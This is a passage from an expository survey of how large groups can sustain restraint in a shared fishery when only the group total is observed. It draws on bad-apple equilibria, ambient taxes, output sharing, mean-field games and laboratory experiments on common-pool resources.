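The outcome depends on whether the group can hold a defector's payoff below the average. Sugaya and Wolitzky call an action population dominant if anyone who takes it gets more than the population average, by an amount at least proportional to the share of people who do something else. Overfishing is population dominant in the running example because everyone benefits equally from the restraint of others, but only those who restrain themselves lose 0.4 by doing so. Ignoring slips, an overfisher's payoff therefore exceeds the average by 0.4 times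 the share who restrain themselves, whatever the others do in response.

A fisher who could cooperate can instead copy a bad apple from the first season onwards. Because nobody knows how many bad apples there are, one more hardly looks unusual, and the others treat him almost exactly as they treat a real one. He therefore earns nearly what a bad apple earns, which is above the average. In equilibrium, copying can't earn more than cooperating, so cooperators must earn nearly as much as bad apples, which is possible only if almost nobody limits their catch.

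The result holds for any discount factor and any quality of monitoring. If each of 10,000 fishers is a bad apple with probability 1%, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound limits the average payoff to about 0.11 a season, compared with 0.6 under full restraint. With a million fishers, the limit is about 0.01. If the fishers knew there were exactly 100 bad apples, the argument would fail, because a 101st permanent overfisher would reveal that someone was pretending.

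Targeted punishment requires the culprit to hold back while the others take turns overfishing. An ordinary fisher might accept that to avoid something worse, but a bad apple won't. The group can then only respond by overfishing too, which hurts everyone equally.

Rewards funded by the group don't solve the problem either. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's public goods game, players can send money to anyone for a small transaction cost, so the group could pay only those who contribute. But the players have to supply the money, and one who neither contributes nor pays still does better than average. Fines can work because they take money from defectors without their consent. In the fishery, a fine of 0.5 for each overfished catch would leave an overfisher 0.1 worse off than someone who showed restraint. Rewards can also work if the money comes from an outsider who is rich enough and known to be willing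 to pay.

Fishers who depend on one another in other ways may not need fines. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, people meet in pairs and can help each other. When one helps, he loses C, his partner gains B and everyone else gains X. If X is below (B − C)/2, people who are patient enough and see what everyone does can sustain cooperation by refusing to help known defectors. For example, if a fisher loses 1 by towing a stranded boat back to harbour and the stranded boat gains 3, this works as long as each bystander gains less than 1. When bystanders gain more, a defector benefits so much from the help others give one another that refusing to help him no longer puts him below the average.

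## Taxes and sharing rules based on the group total

An outside authority that can take money from the fishers can give each of them a reason to limit his catch, even if it sees only the group's total. This works within a single season, so the fishers don't have to be patient, and the incentive doesn't weaken as the group grows. The idea comes from the economics of teamwork, where people also see the joint result but not each person's contribution.

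### Why a team can't simply share what it makes

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied how to pay people whose individual effort nobody can observe. Economists call a partnership's sharing rule budget-balanced if it divides the whole output among the members. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the proof that no budget-balanced rule can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

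The proof adds up the pay cuts needed to deter slacking. At the efficient level, a little more effort from any member costs him about as much as it produces. A member who slacks enough to lower output by 1 saves about 1 in effort, so only a pay cut of at least 1 deters him. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay has to fall by that much. In a team of ten, pay must fall by at least 10 in total, but the team has only 1 less to share out.

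Payments between fishers who are all meant to restrain themselves fail for the same reason, because they can't make the group as a whole poorer. An outsider can do that by taking money from the group. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus that exceeds the cost of his effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. Holmstrom concluded that running such unbalanced schemes is a reason to have an owner who is partly separate from the workers. Without one, members who missed the target would still have the money for the unpaid bonuses and would be tempted to share it. But the outsider is also tempted to cheat, because if he collects 0.4 from each of 1,000 fishers after a single breach, he can afford to bribe someone to commit it.

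VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* also points out that the harsh penalty in an all-or-nothing scheme doesn't work when the link between effort and results is uncertain, and that teams may then have to be smaller. In the fishery with 10% slips, one of 1,000 fishers can change the chance of a fine by at most 3.4 percentage points. To deter a fisher from taking a gain of 0.32, the fine would have to be about 9.5 per fisher, or nearly 18 seasons' income, and everyone would owe it about every other season.

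### Charging every fisher for the whole damage

A charge that rises steadily with the total avoids this problem. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed one for farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the pollution in a stream but can't trace it to particular farms. If x is the measured pollution and x̄ the target, each farm pays

T(x) = t(x − x̄) + k if x is above the target, and t(x − x̄) otherwise.

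The farm pays the rate t on the whole group's excess pollution, not just its own share, and receives a subsidy at the same rate when pollution is below the target. This part of the payment is an ambient tax. The other part, k, is a fixed fine for missing the target.

Segerson shows that either part alone can induce the right amount of pollution control if farmers care only about their average income. The fixed fine must equal the cost of a little more control divided by the resulting change in the chance of meeting the target. That change is tiny in a large group. The tax rate depends instead on how much one farm's control lowers expected pollution, and this effect needn't shrink when other farms join. If each unit of pollution does the same damage, the right tax rate equals the damage per unit.

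In the fishery, one overfished catch reduces the other fishers' combined payoff by 1 − 1/N. Suppose the authority charges every fisher this amount for each overfished catch above the number it expects from slips, and pays every fisher the same amount for each one below that number.

| Fishers (N) | Net loss to a fisher from one overfished catch | Total the authority collects for that catch | Typical swing in each fisher's bill, with 10% slips |
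|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 99 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 999 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 9,999 | 30 |

The incentive is the same in every row. Random slips by other fishers don't weaken it, because one more overfished catch adds the same amount to a fisher's bill regardless of the rest of the count. Survey errors don't weaken it either, as long as the survey is right on average.

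The earlier limits on large groups don't apply here because they assume a bound on how much a fisher can lose, whereas the ambient tax lets the sums at stake grow with the size of the group.

A lower rate would reduce the swings, since anything above 0.4 deters overfishing. But the bills must vary to some extent. For a single season's payments, the relation between incentives and detectability becomes

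gain from deviating ≤ √( detectability × variance of the payment ).

With a gain of 0.32 and a detectability of 7.11/N, the typical swing must be at least 0.12√N. A tax of 0.4 produces this minimum. For 1,000 fishers, the minimum is 3.8 a season, seven times their average income. If the announced share also has a survey error of one percentage point, the minimum for 10,000 fishers rises from 12 to about 42, and in larger groups it grows almost in proportion to N.

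Segerson suggests carrying account balances forward, so that credits from good periods offset charges from bad ones. This helps slowly, since after 50 seasons a typical balance for one of 1,000 fishers would be a credit or debt of about 27, as much as he had earned over those seasons.

Group size is therefore a problem again if fishers can go bankrupt. Under any form of charge, the gap between a fisher's highest and lowest possible bills must be at least his gain divided by his influence on the count. This minimum gap is 0.8 for ten fishers, 3 for a hundred and 9.5 for a thousand. If a fisher can lose no more than one season's income of 0.54, even a group of ten is too large.

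Fishery regulators often use a penalty that is capped in this way. They set a limit for a whole fleet and close the fishery if the fleet exceeds it. Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, gives the example of Hawaii's swordfish boats, which share one limit on the sea turtles they catch by accident. A closure costs a boat at most the income it would have earned while the fishery is shut, so when catches are noisy, the threat of closure influences each boat less in a larger fleet.

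Segerson's 1985 paper acknowledges other difficulties. Every farm gets credit for the whole reduction in pollution, so subsidies can far exceed the benefit. The regulator can limit the subsidies by combining a low tax rate with a fixed fine, but a fixed fine has little effect in a large group. The regulator also has to know how much damage the pollution does, what it costs to control and how each farm affects the stream, which requires a separate model of each watershed.

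### How people respond to an ambient tax

Early experiments with group penalties were discouraging. According to Spraggon (1999), in *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups*, Nalbantian and Schotter concluded in 1997 that groups need costly monitoring or competition between teams. Under an all-or-nothing contract, the efficient outcome is only one of many equilibria, because people have no reason to make an effort if they expect the group to miss the target. Segerson's tax can make the efficient outcome the only equilibrium.

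Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, tested four such contracts and found that some could bring a group's total to the target, even with uncertainty. However, individuals often didn't choose what was best for them, and some who did still paid heavy fines.

Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, describes a typical design. Six people each choose a number x from 0 to 100 and earn 25 − 0.002(100 − x)². Each then pays a tax of 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeds 150, or receives 0.3 for every unit below 150. Everyone would choose 100 without the tax, for a total of 600. The tax makes 25 each person's best choice, whatever the others do.

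The total averaged 158 in three sessions where players had full information about the others' payoffs, 175 when they knew the size of their group but not the others' payoffs, and 151 when they knew neither. Groups whose members had different maximum choices did worse, averaging between 170 and 197. At 197, the tax was about 14 each, so a player who made the choice the regulator wanted lost slightly more than the 13.75 he had earned before tax. In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon (2002) found that about two thirds of subjects behaved as if they were maximizing their own payoffs.

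If all six players in the same design colluded and chose 0, each would earn 50, mostly in subsidies, instead of 13.75. The regulator would pay out 270 for a reduction worth 45 to society. A colluding group counts the tax on all its members as its own cost, so it responds as though the rate were n times higher.

The right tax rate therefore differs by a factor of n between groups that collude and groups that don't. Millock and Salanié show in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that this difference severely limits a regulator who can't tell which kind of group it faces. If individual monitoring is possible but costly, they recommend offering cooperative groups a low ambient tax and taxing the members of other groups on their own emissions.

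In the laboratory, Suter, Vossler and colleagues found that players who couldn't talk kept emissions close to the optimum under two forms of ambient tax (*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, 2008). Vossler, Poe and colleagues found that communication made fixed fines more efficient (*Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, 2006). This makes sense because players facing a fixed fine must agree on which of several equilibria to play.

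Suter and colleagues also tried dividing the tax by the number of polluters, n, and letting them talk. This makes the tax bills much smaller, but a polluter who acts alone has only 1/n of the proper incentive, so the scheme works only if the group cooperates. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group* with 160 students in groups of four or eight, who could communicate every four rounds. The efficient choice was 8 tokens each. Groups of four averaged 8.6 tokens and chose the efficient number 79% of the time, while groups of eight averaged 10.6 and did so 60% of the time.

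The researchers attribute the difference to fear of being the only one to cooperate. A player who kept to 8 tokens while everyone else acted selfishly earned 23% less than in the selfish equilibrium in a group of four, and 32% less in a group of eight. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that this loss was only 10%, groups of eight complied 85% of the time. The experiment doesn't test whether the full tax still works in larger groups, since that tax's incentive doesn't depend on cooperation. But if all eight players had invested one token too many, each would have owed 416 points under the full tax, compared with 52 under the divided tax. Sarr and colleagues doubt that such collective penalties would be politically feasible.

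### Keeping the fines in the group

In 1991 Xepapadeas proposed a way to avoid large payments to the regulator. If pollution is too high, the regulator fines one polluter chosen at random and gives the money to the others. Suppose a fishery with 1,000 fishers uses the same rule with a fine of 400. Each fisher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 400, which costs him 0.4 on average. He also has a 999 in 1,000 chance of receiving 400/999, which gains him 0.4 on average. These cancel, so the fine deters nobody who cares only about his average income.

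Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, showed that the scheme can work if firms are sufficiently averse to risk, because they then dislike the lottery itself. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the opposite lottery, a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when output is low, works in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balanced contract. Each member would probably lose when output is low, and the small chance of a large prize does little to offset that for someone who dislikes risk.

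A random fine can also deter people who don't mind risk if the regulator keeps the money. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, compared this version with collective fines in Costa Rica, using 16 pairs of coffee mill managers and 37 pairs of students. Each player could cut pollution by 0 to 3 units, with a fine if the pair's total was below 4. The efficient choice was 2 each, but 1 each was also an equilibrium.

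Managers chose the efficient pair in 13% to 38% of cases under collective fines, and in 50% to 69% under the random fines that followed. But students who faced random fines first did better under the collective fines that followed, so practice probably explains most of the improvement. Every manager who received a random fine cut pollution more afterwards, compared with about half of the students. With only two players, each can work out what the other did from the total, so the experiment provides little evidence about large groups.

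A group can balance its budget without relying on risk aversion if it is split into two teams with separate totals. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes less pay the other in proportion to the difference. In an accompanying experiment, this scheme raised contributions almost to the optimum with suitable parameters.

The fishers could copy this by dividing into two harbours of 500. For each overfished catch that one harbour took beyond the other's total, every fisher in that harbour would pay 0.5 and every fisher in the other would receive 0.5. Overfishing would then cost a fisher more than he gains, whatever the size of the group, and no money would leave the fishery. But the bills would still swing by about 4.7 a season, and each harbour would profit from encouraging overfishing in the other.

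### Free riding as a brake on overfishing

Sharing output makes people work less, which hurts a team but can help a fishery where everyone fishes too much. An extra hour of fishing earns a fisher roughly the average catch per hour, A, but raises the fishery's total catch by only the marginal catch, F′. The difference is fish that others would have caught. If he has to split his catch equally with partners, he keeps less of what the extra hour earns, and with the right number of partners he fishes the amount that is best for the whole group.

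To find that number, divide n fishers into groups of m that share their catch equally. If F is the total catch, X everyone's effort, X_g the group's effort and r the cost of a unit of effort, a fisher who works x units earns

(1/m) × (X_g/X) × F(X) − r × x.

He stops adding effort when a further unit brings him no more than it costs. If all groups work equally hard, X_g/X is m/n and this happens when

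(1/m) × [ A(1 − m/n) + F′ × m/n ] = r.

The best total effort for the fishery is the one at which F′ = r. Substituting F′ for r and rearranging gives

1/m = 1/n + (F′/A)(1 − 1/n).

In *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues used a resource with output F(X) = 32.5X − 0.09375X², a cost of 3.25 per unit of effort and 12 users. The best total effort is 156, where the average product A is 17.875 and the marginal product F′ is 3.25. The formula gives 1/m = 1/12 + 2/12, so m is 4, the group size that Schott and colleagues had identified as optimal and tested in 2007. Without sharing, the 12 users would put in 288 units and earn 28% of the best possible profit.

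As n grows, m levels off at A/F′, which is 5.5 here. A fisher in a very large fishery ignores almost all of the harm he does to others. The share he ignores can't exceed 100%, so the number of partners needed to offset it has an upper limit.

| Users (n) | Best group size (m) | Number of groups | Share of the best profit without sharing | The same, if partners collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0 | 3 | 28% | 75% |
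| 100 | 5.3 | 19 | 4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 183 | 0.4% | 2% |

The scheme does not require fishers to be patient or wealthy, since each hands over only part of his catch. It needs a separate total for each group, so a large fishery needs many totals, but partners who land their catch together already produce that figure.

The last column shows the weakness of sharing when partners agree to work hard. Each group then behaves like a single fisher competing with the others. In *Shut Up and Fish*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2009) calculate that three colluding groups would put in 234 units instead of 156. Much of the benefit remains with three groups, but with 183 groups the fishery is nearly as badly off as it was without sharing.

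An experiment tested this with 240 people in groups of four over 15 rounds. Without communication, groups of four achieved full efficiency. When partners could talk in an online chat room, they slacked less and total profits fell, especially if the partnerships stayed the same from round to round. When people could talk only within groups that differed from their partnerships, the results were indistinguishable from those without communication. Even when partners could talk, sharing did better than having no sharing and letting all 12 users talk.

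People may also choose suitable partnerships themselves. Cherry, Salant and Uler (2010), in *Size Matters (in Output-Sharing Groups)*, let subjects vote on how many groups to form. They usually chose the optimal number, and sharing cut the inefficiency by 50% to 71%.

Some fishing communities already share their catches. Buckley and colleagues cite Japanese fishers who pool their catches and consistently catch more per unit of effort than others in the same area who don't. In Tonga, fishers from Lofanga share within changing groups and catch significantly more per unit of effort than fishers from 'Uiha, who share within fixed groups. This fits the laboratory finding that groups collude less when their members change, although the two communities may differ in other ways.

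## Coordinating on the average without policing

Punishments, taxes and sharing rules give people a reason to hold back when they would rather not. But a fisher who is willing to hold back still has to work out by how much, which may depend on what everyone else is doing. He might be able to work this out from his own state and the group average, even if that information can't make him hold back.

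In the running example, restraint means the same catch every season, so there is nothing to work out. Suppose instead that weather, repairs and new gear keep pushing each boat's effort away from its agreed level, and the fleet has to keep correcting it.

### When everyone wants the same thing

*Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2016) studies teams, which are groups whose members share one objective. One example is a company that balances demand on a power grid by controlling many air conditioners. Each member knows its own state and the mean of all the states, which the paper calls mean-field sharing. Team problems in which members have different information are usually hard to solve, even with two members, but this one has a simple solution if the states change linearly, the costs are quadratic and the members are interchangeable.

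For the fishery, let xᵢ be the number of hours by which fisher i's weekly effort exceeds the agreed level. Each season he adjusts it by uᵢ, and chance adds a disturbance wᵢ, so next season's excess is xᵢ + uᵢ + wᵢ. Write x̄ for the average excess and ū for the average adjustment, and suppose that the fleet's cost each season is

average of (0.5xᵢ² + uᵢ²) + 2.7x̄².

The first two terms are the costs of being off plan and of adjusting. The last is the damage when the whole fleet fishes too much.

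The trick is to split each fisher's excess into the fleet's average, x̄, and his own deviation from it, xᵢ − x̄. The average of xᵢ² equals the average of (xᵢ − x̄)² plus x̄², and the same goes for the adjustments. The cost therefore separates into two parts that have nothing to do with each other:

average of [0.5(xᵢ − x̄)² + (uᵢ − ū)²], and 3.2x̄² + ū².

Each part is a standard problem of steering a quantity back to zero. If q is the weight on the squared gap and all seasons count equally, the best policy removes a fraction M/(M + 1) of the gap each season, where M² = q(M + 1). For q = 0.5, M is 1 and the fraction is one half. For q = 3.2, M is 4 and the fraction is four fifths. So the best rule for every fisher is

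uᵢ = −0.5(xᵢ − x̄) − 0.8x̄.

A fisher who is 10 hours over when the fleet averages 5 hours over should cut 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 hours, the same amount that a planner who could see every boat would tell him to cut.

Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the best rule in such problems is unique and linear in a member's own state and the mean. Calculating it is no harder for 10,000 members than for ten. The disturbances don't have to be normally distributed and can hit several members at once, but they must be independent from one round to the next. Everyone also has to know how the system works and what the costs are.

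The fleet may not even need the announcement, because each fisher can use a forecast of the average instead. In this example, the forecast soon settles at zero. Arabneydi and Mahajan show that if the disturbances are independent across members, the loss from using the forecast shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because chance variations cancel out in a large group. Here, relying on the forecast raises the fleet's total cost by 4.6% with ten fishers and by 0.06% with 1,000. If half of the variation comes from shocks that hit every boat alike, such as bad weather, the increase is about 12% even in the largest fleet. For a large team, then, the announced average is useful mainly because it shows the effect of shocks that hit everyone at once.

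A second paper by Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020), *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing*, dropped the linear and quadratic assumptions. Each controller now needs the number of members in each state, which is more information than the mean unless there are only two states. The method also works if this information is noisy, in which case the controllers track the probability of each possible distribution. But it finds only the best rule that all members can share, which can still perform poorly.

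Interchangeable people can use the group average to work out how much to do in total, but not who should do what. Suppose ten boats have ten fishing spots, each with room for one boat. If boat 1 always goes to spot 1, boat 2 to spot 2 and so on, they never get in each other's way. But if all ten follow one rule that depends only on where a boat is now and how the fleet is spread out, two boats that start at the same spot will always move together. When starting spots are random, all ten boats start at different spots only 0.04% of the time.

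All of this assumes that the fishers share a goal. Suppose instead that each fisher cares only about his own cost, 0.5xᵢ² + uᵢ² + 2.7x̄². In a large fleet his effort barely moves x̄, so he treats the last term as beyond his control and removes half of his own excess. The fisher who should cut 6.5 hours for the common goal cuts only 5, even though he can calculate the larger cut from his own effort and the average.

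### A fisher too small to matter

Mean-field games describe populations so large that no single player affects the average. Lasry and Lions introduced them in the mid-2000s, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines did so independently. To find an equilibrium, one guesses how the population will behave over time and works out each player's best response. If these responses together produce the guessed behaviour, that behaviour is a mean-field equilibrium.

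In the running fishery example, a fisher earns more by overfishing whatever the others do, so overfishing is the best response to any guess about them. The only guess that comes true is that everybody overfishes and earns 0.

Mean-field control uses the same population but optimizes a single rule that everyone follows. In the fishery, the best rule is for all fishers to restrain, which earns them 0.6. The two calculations differ only in whether the average moves when the fisher's rule changes. The fisher's information makes no difference, since a negligible fisher overfishes even when he sees the exact share every season.

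### Partly selfish fishers and a shrinking stock

Many real commons do better than this. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, explain the difference by assuming that people are not entirely selfish. In their fishery, each fisher steers his effort X up or down at a rate α, while chance also pushes it around:

dX = α dt + σ dW,

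where W is a continuous random walk and σ is the size of the noise. The fish stock K follows

dK/dt = rK(1 − K/κ) − qKX̄.

The first term is natural growth, which is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum, κ, and stops when the stock is full. The second is the catch, which rises with the stock, the average effort X̄ and the size of the fleet, q. A fisher's profit at any moment is

(p₀ − p₁qKX̄) × KX − c₁X − (c₂/2)X² − (c₃/2)α².

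The expression in brackets is the price of fish, which falls as the fleet lands more. The other terms are the cost of effort and the cost of changing it.

In the simulations, the maximum stock is 1, r is 0.75 and q is 1. The stock starts at 0.7 and average effort at 1, so at first the fleet catches 0.70 per unit of time while natural growth adds 0.16. Dayanıklı and Laurière treat 30% of the unfished stock as the level at which managers should worry, based on a World Wildlife Fund report. At a constant average effort X̄, the stock settles at 1 − X̄/0.75, so the fleet would have to cut its average effort to 0.525 to keep the stock at 30%. Over four units of time, wholly selfish fishers push the stock below 30%, while fishers who maximize their joint profit keep it at around 50%.

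A selfish fisher ignores that his catch leaves the others fewer fish and lowers the price they get. The joint plan takes both effects into account, so some of the restraint in this model is the kind a cartel would practise. In the model, fish left in the water at the end have no value, even to fishers who cooperate.

Dayanıklı and Laurière add cooperation in two ways. In the mixed-individual model, everyone is selfish to the same degree, λ. When a fisher plans his effort, he replaces the fleet's average with

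λX̄ + (1 − λ)E[X],

where E[X] is his own expected effort. At λ = 1 he takes the average as given, and at λ = 0 he plans as if everyone will do whatever he does. They call 1 − λ his altruism, but he doesn't add other people's profits to his own. He reasons as though a fraction 1 − λ of the fleet would copy him. In the running example, restraint then appears to gain him (1 − λ) − 0.4, so he restrains if λ is below 0.6.

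In the mixed-population model, a share p of the fishers are wholly selfish. The rest choose a joint plan that maximizes their own group's average profit, taking the selfish fishers' behaviour into account. In the running example, each cooperator earns (1 − p) − 0.4 if all cooperators restrain, so they restrain if p is below 0.6.

| Selfishness (λ or p) | Share who restrain in the running example, all partly selfish | The same, some wholly selfish | Stock in Dayanıklı and Laurière's model, all partly selfish | The same, some wholly selfish |
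|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | stays above 30% | stays above 30% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | stays above | stays above |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | stays above | falls below |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | stays above | falls below |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | falls below | falls below |

Dayanıklı and Laurière conclude that it is better for everyone to cooperate partly than for some to cooperate fully and the rest to be selfish, because selfish fishers take advantage of the others' restraint. When 30% of the fleet is selfish, those fishers raise their effort, and the cooperators cut theirs further to protect the stock. In the running example with p = 0.5, a cooperator earns 0.1 a season and a selfish fisher earns 0.5.

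This ranking depends on how the cooperators respond to selfish fishers. In an earlier model by Carmona and colleagues, cooperators follow the plan that would be best if everyone cooperated, even if others don't. Under that rule, 30% of the fishers in the running example would still restrain themselves at p = 0.7, whereas nobody does if everyone is 70% selfish. The simulations also use one set of illustrative values rather than estimates for a real fishery.

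Nobody enforces this cooperation. If a fisher with λ = 0.5 became wholly selfish, he would fish more and earn more, and everybody else would carry on as before. Unlike the ordinary fishers in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of bad apples, the cooperators here aren't tempted to copy the overfishers, because they have a different objective. The model also keeps their degree of selfishness fixed, whereas many people in experiments cooperate only as long as others do.

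The fishers don't need the announced average either. The stock has no random shocks of its own, and in an infinite fleet the individual disturbances cancel out, so everyone can calculate the paths of the stock and average effort in advance. Each fisher's best plan therefore depends only on the date and his own effort. The earlier paper *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) solved linear-quadratic versions of both models, and there too the average follows a predictable path.

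### From an infinite fleet to a finite one

Real fleets are finite, so the results are useful only if they hold approximately for large finite groups. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that, for any small number ε, no fisher in a large enough group can gain more than ε by abandoning the mean-field plan while the others follow it. A similar theorem covers the mixed population, where the cooperators can't gain much by changing their joint plan either.

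The theorem doesn't specify how large the group must be, so we can't use it to determine whether 500 fishers are enough. The proof also assumes bounded costs and a state that changes only through a player's own steering and noise. In the fishery, profits have no such bound and the stock responds to everybody's effort. Dayanıklı and Laurière write that the results extend to models with a shared resource, but they don't separately prove the approximation for that case.

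More importantly, the theorem shows only that mean-field behaviour is nearly an equilibrium in a large finite group. The group may also have very different equilibria. For example, a thousand selfish fishers who see the exact group average can overfish forever, as the mean-field game predicts, or they can restrain themselves under a trigger strategy.

### Retaliation that disappears in the limit

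Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019) constructed such equilibria in *Discrete Mean Field Games*. In one example, each of N players is either cooperating or defecting, and players get the chance to change one at a time. After rescaling, the payoffs are the same as in the running fishery example, except that the cost of restraint is 0.5 instead of 0.4. Every player's rule is to cooperate if the share of cooperators is exactly 100% and to defect otherwise.

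After a defection, the others switch as their turns come, so cooperation decays gradually. Let β be the rate at which players discount the future, per average interval between a player's turns. If the cost of restraint is c, the defector gains c/β in total and loses about 1/(β(β + 1)), so the threat deters defection if c is below 1/(β + 1). At a cost of 0.5, β must be below 1, and at the fishery's cost of 0.4, it must be below 1.5. Neither limit tightens as the group grows.

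Cooperation is an equilibrium in every large finite group, but in the mean-field game everybody defects. Players who see the exact share of cooperators can detect a single defector in a finite group, but in an infinite population one defector leaves the share at 100%, so nobody reacts. As Doncel and colleagues note, their rule is discontinuous, because players react as strongly to the smallest possible drop as to a large one. The anti-folk theorems for repeated games exclude this kind of response.

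The same thing happens when all players move at once. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1 a round, mutual cooperation gives each 2, and a lone defector among many cooperators gets about 3. The players agree to defect for five rounds and then cooperate for as long as everyone has kept to the plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan gives each player an average of 1.59 a round, and changing the length of the opening phase changes the average. In the mean-field game, a player who always defects averages 2.18 because no punishment follows. Doncel and colleagues conclude that the folk theorem does not carry over to the limit.

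A known end date undoes cooperation in the running fishery example, but it doesn't necessarily rule out retaliation. Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone choosing it is also an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and it leaves everyone worse off than mutual defection. The players cooperate until a set date and then defect until the end, but if anyone breaks this plan, they all punish instead. If the game lasts long enough, this threat sustains the plan in finite groups, but it disappears in the mean-field game.

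Doncel and colleagues also prove that finite groups do behave like the mean-field game if players base their actions only on the date and their own state. Any sequence of equilibria in such strategies has limits that are mean-field equilibria. To retaliate, a group therefore has to react to the average, and in these examples knowing the exact average is enough.

### Retaliation that survives

*An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2019) describes a game in which noise does not prevent cooperation, however many players there are. Each player steers a point that random noise also moves. One part of his cost depends on his own steering and position, and the other depends on where the other players are. He has no influence on the second part, so in the mean-field game he ignores how his own position affects everyone else. The mean-field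 game has only one equilibrium, and it is worse than the social optimum.

The players see everyone's current position and remember all past ones, but they can't see how anyone steers. So a player who is out of place at any given moment may have cheated or been unlucky. Each player minimizes his average cost over an infinite future, without discounting.

The players agree on how to steer. After a long time T, they start comparing the record of where each player has spent his time with the record the agreement should produce. If anyone's record ever differs by more than a small tolerance, they all switch permanently to a pattern that is bad for everyone. A player who deviates within the tolerance lowers his cost by almost nothing, and one who exceeds it triggers the punishment. Players who keep the agreement rarely trigger the punishment by accident, because the noise averages out over a long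 record. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that, as N grows, such agreements can support any cost from the social optimum up to levels worse than the mean-field equilibrium.

This works because the players can wait as long as they like. They choose T after they know N, and since only the infinite long-run average matters, a cheat gains nothing from what he saves before they catch him. This is a stronger assumption than a discount factor close to 1, which still gives every season some weight. The definition of equilibrium also allows small gains from deviating, so a player can still be slightly dishonest.

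As written, the agreement needs a separate record for each player, which the group average doesn't provide. With unlimited patience, the average could replace those records in the fishery example. Suppose each fisher slips 10% of the time and one of 1,000 always intends to overfish. After 14 seasons, his own record typically shows 12 or 13 overfished catches, compared with one or two for an honest fisher, a gap of about ten standard deviations. His effect on the fleet's total takes about 14,000 seasons, or N times as long, to stand out as clearly. If only the infinite future matters, that delay doesn't matter. At δ = 0.99, a loss 14 seasons away still has 87% of its weight, but one 14,000 seasons away has only about 10⁻⁶¹ of its weight.

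### Lacker's opposite result

Cardaliaguet and Rainer contrast their finding with Lacker's 2018 theorem on games that end at a fixed time. Lacker's players also see and remember everyone's positions, and noise disturbs every player's movements. Yet as N grows, all the equilibria approach those of the mean-field game (in a slightly extended sense).

The two results take their limits in different orders. Lacker fixes the length of the game and lets N grow, so the players never have enough time to average out the noise, whereas Cardaliaguet and Rainer let the players observe one another for as long as a group of their size requires. Doncel and colleagues' example with a known end date doesn't contradict Lacker either, because in that example a player's state reveals what he chose.

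| Result | What players can react to | Noise | Horizon | Equilibria as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doncel and colleagues, no reaction to others | own state and the date | random changes of state allowed | finite, or infinite with discounting | only those of the mean-field game |
| Doncel and colleagues, retaliation | the exact share in each state | none that hides a choice | finite, or infinite with discounting | cooperation survives in every large finite group |
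| Lacker | everyone's present and past positions | hides individual choices | finite | only those of the mean-field game |
| Cardaliaguet and Rainer | everyone's present and past positions | averages out over time | infinite, no discounting | many, including the social optimum |

Lacker's players can't cooperate, even though they have a separate record for each person, because they can hurt a suspect only by changing the behaviour of the population as a whole. Cardaliaguet and Rainer explain that, on average over the players, one player's deviation hardly changes the distribution of the population. An authority that can only open or close the season faces a similar limit. If Lacker's players could fine one another individually, a player's costs would depend on his own record as well as on the population, and the theorem would no longer apply.

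## Experiments in which people see only the total

Restraint and permanent overfishing are both equilibria for patient players who see an exact group total, so we can't tell from the theory which one a real group would reach. Economists have studied this in the laboratory, usually by having a few students share an imaginary resource, with real money at stake, and controlling what each student sees.

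### The total alone or everyone's choices

*Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons* (Villena and Zecchetto, 2011) reports the experiment closest to the fishery. In it, 48 Chilean students played 20 rounds in groups of eight, without talking. In each round, every student divided 30 tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a common resource. After each round, students in half of the groups learned only their own payoff and the group's total effort. Students in the other groups also saw what each member had put in and earned.

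In this game, each token in the common resource earns a profit proportional to 144 minus the group's total, so profit falls to zero when the total reaches 144. The group earns the most when the total is 72, or nine tokens each. Selfish players who respond to one another put in 16 each, for a total of 128, and earn 39.5% of the maximum profit.

Groups that saw only the total put in about 128 tokens. Groups that saw everything averaged close to 136, a level at which only about 21% of the profit remains. Average earnings, including returns from the private investment, were $17.68 when students saw only the total and $15.54 when they saw everything. Students chose nine tokens or fewer in 10.6% of decisions when they saw only the total and in 4.6% when they saw everything.

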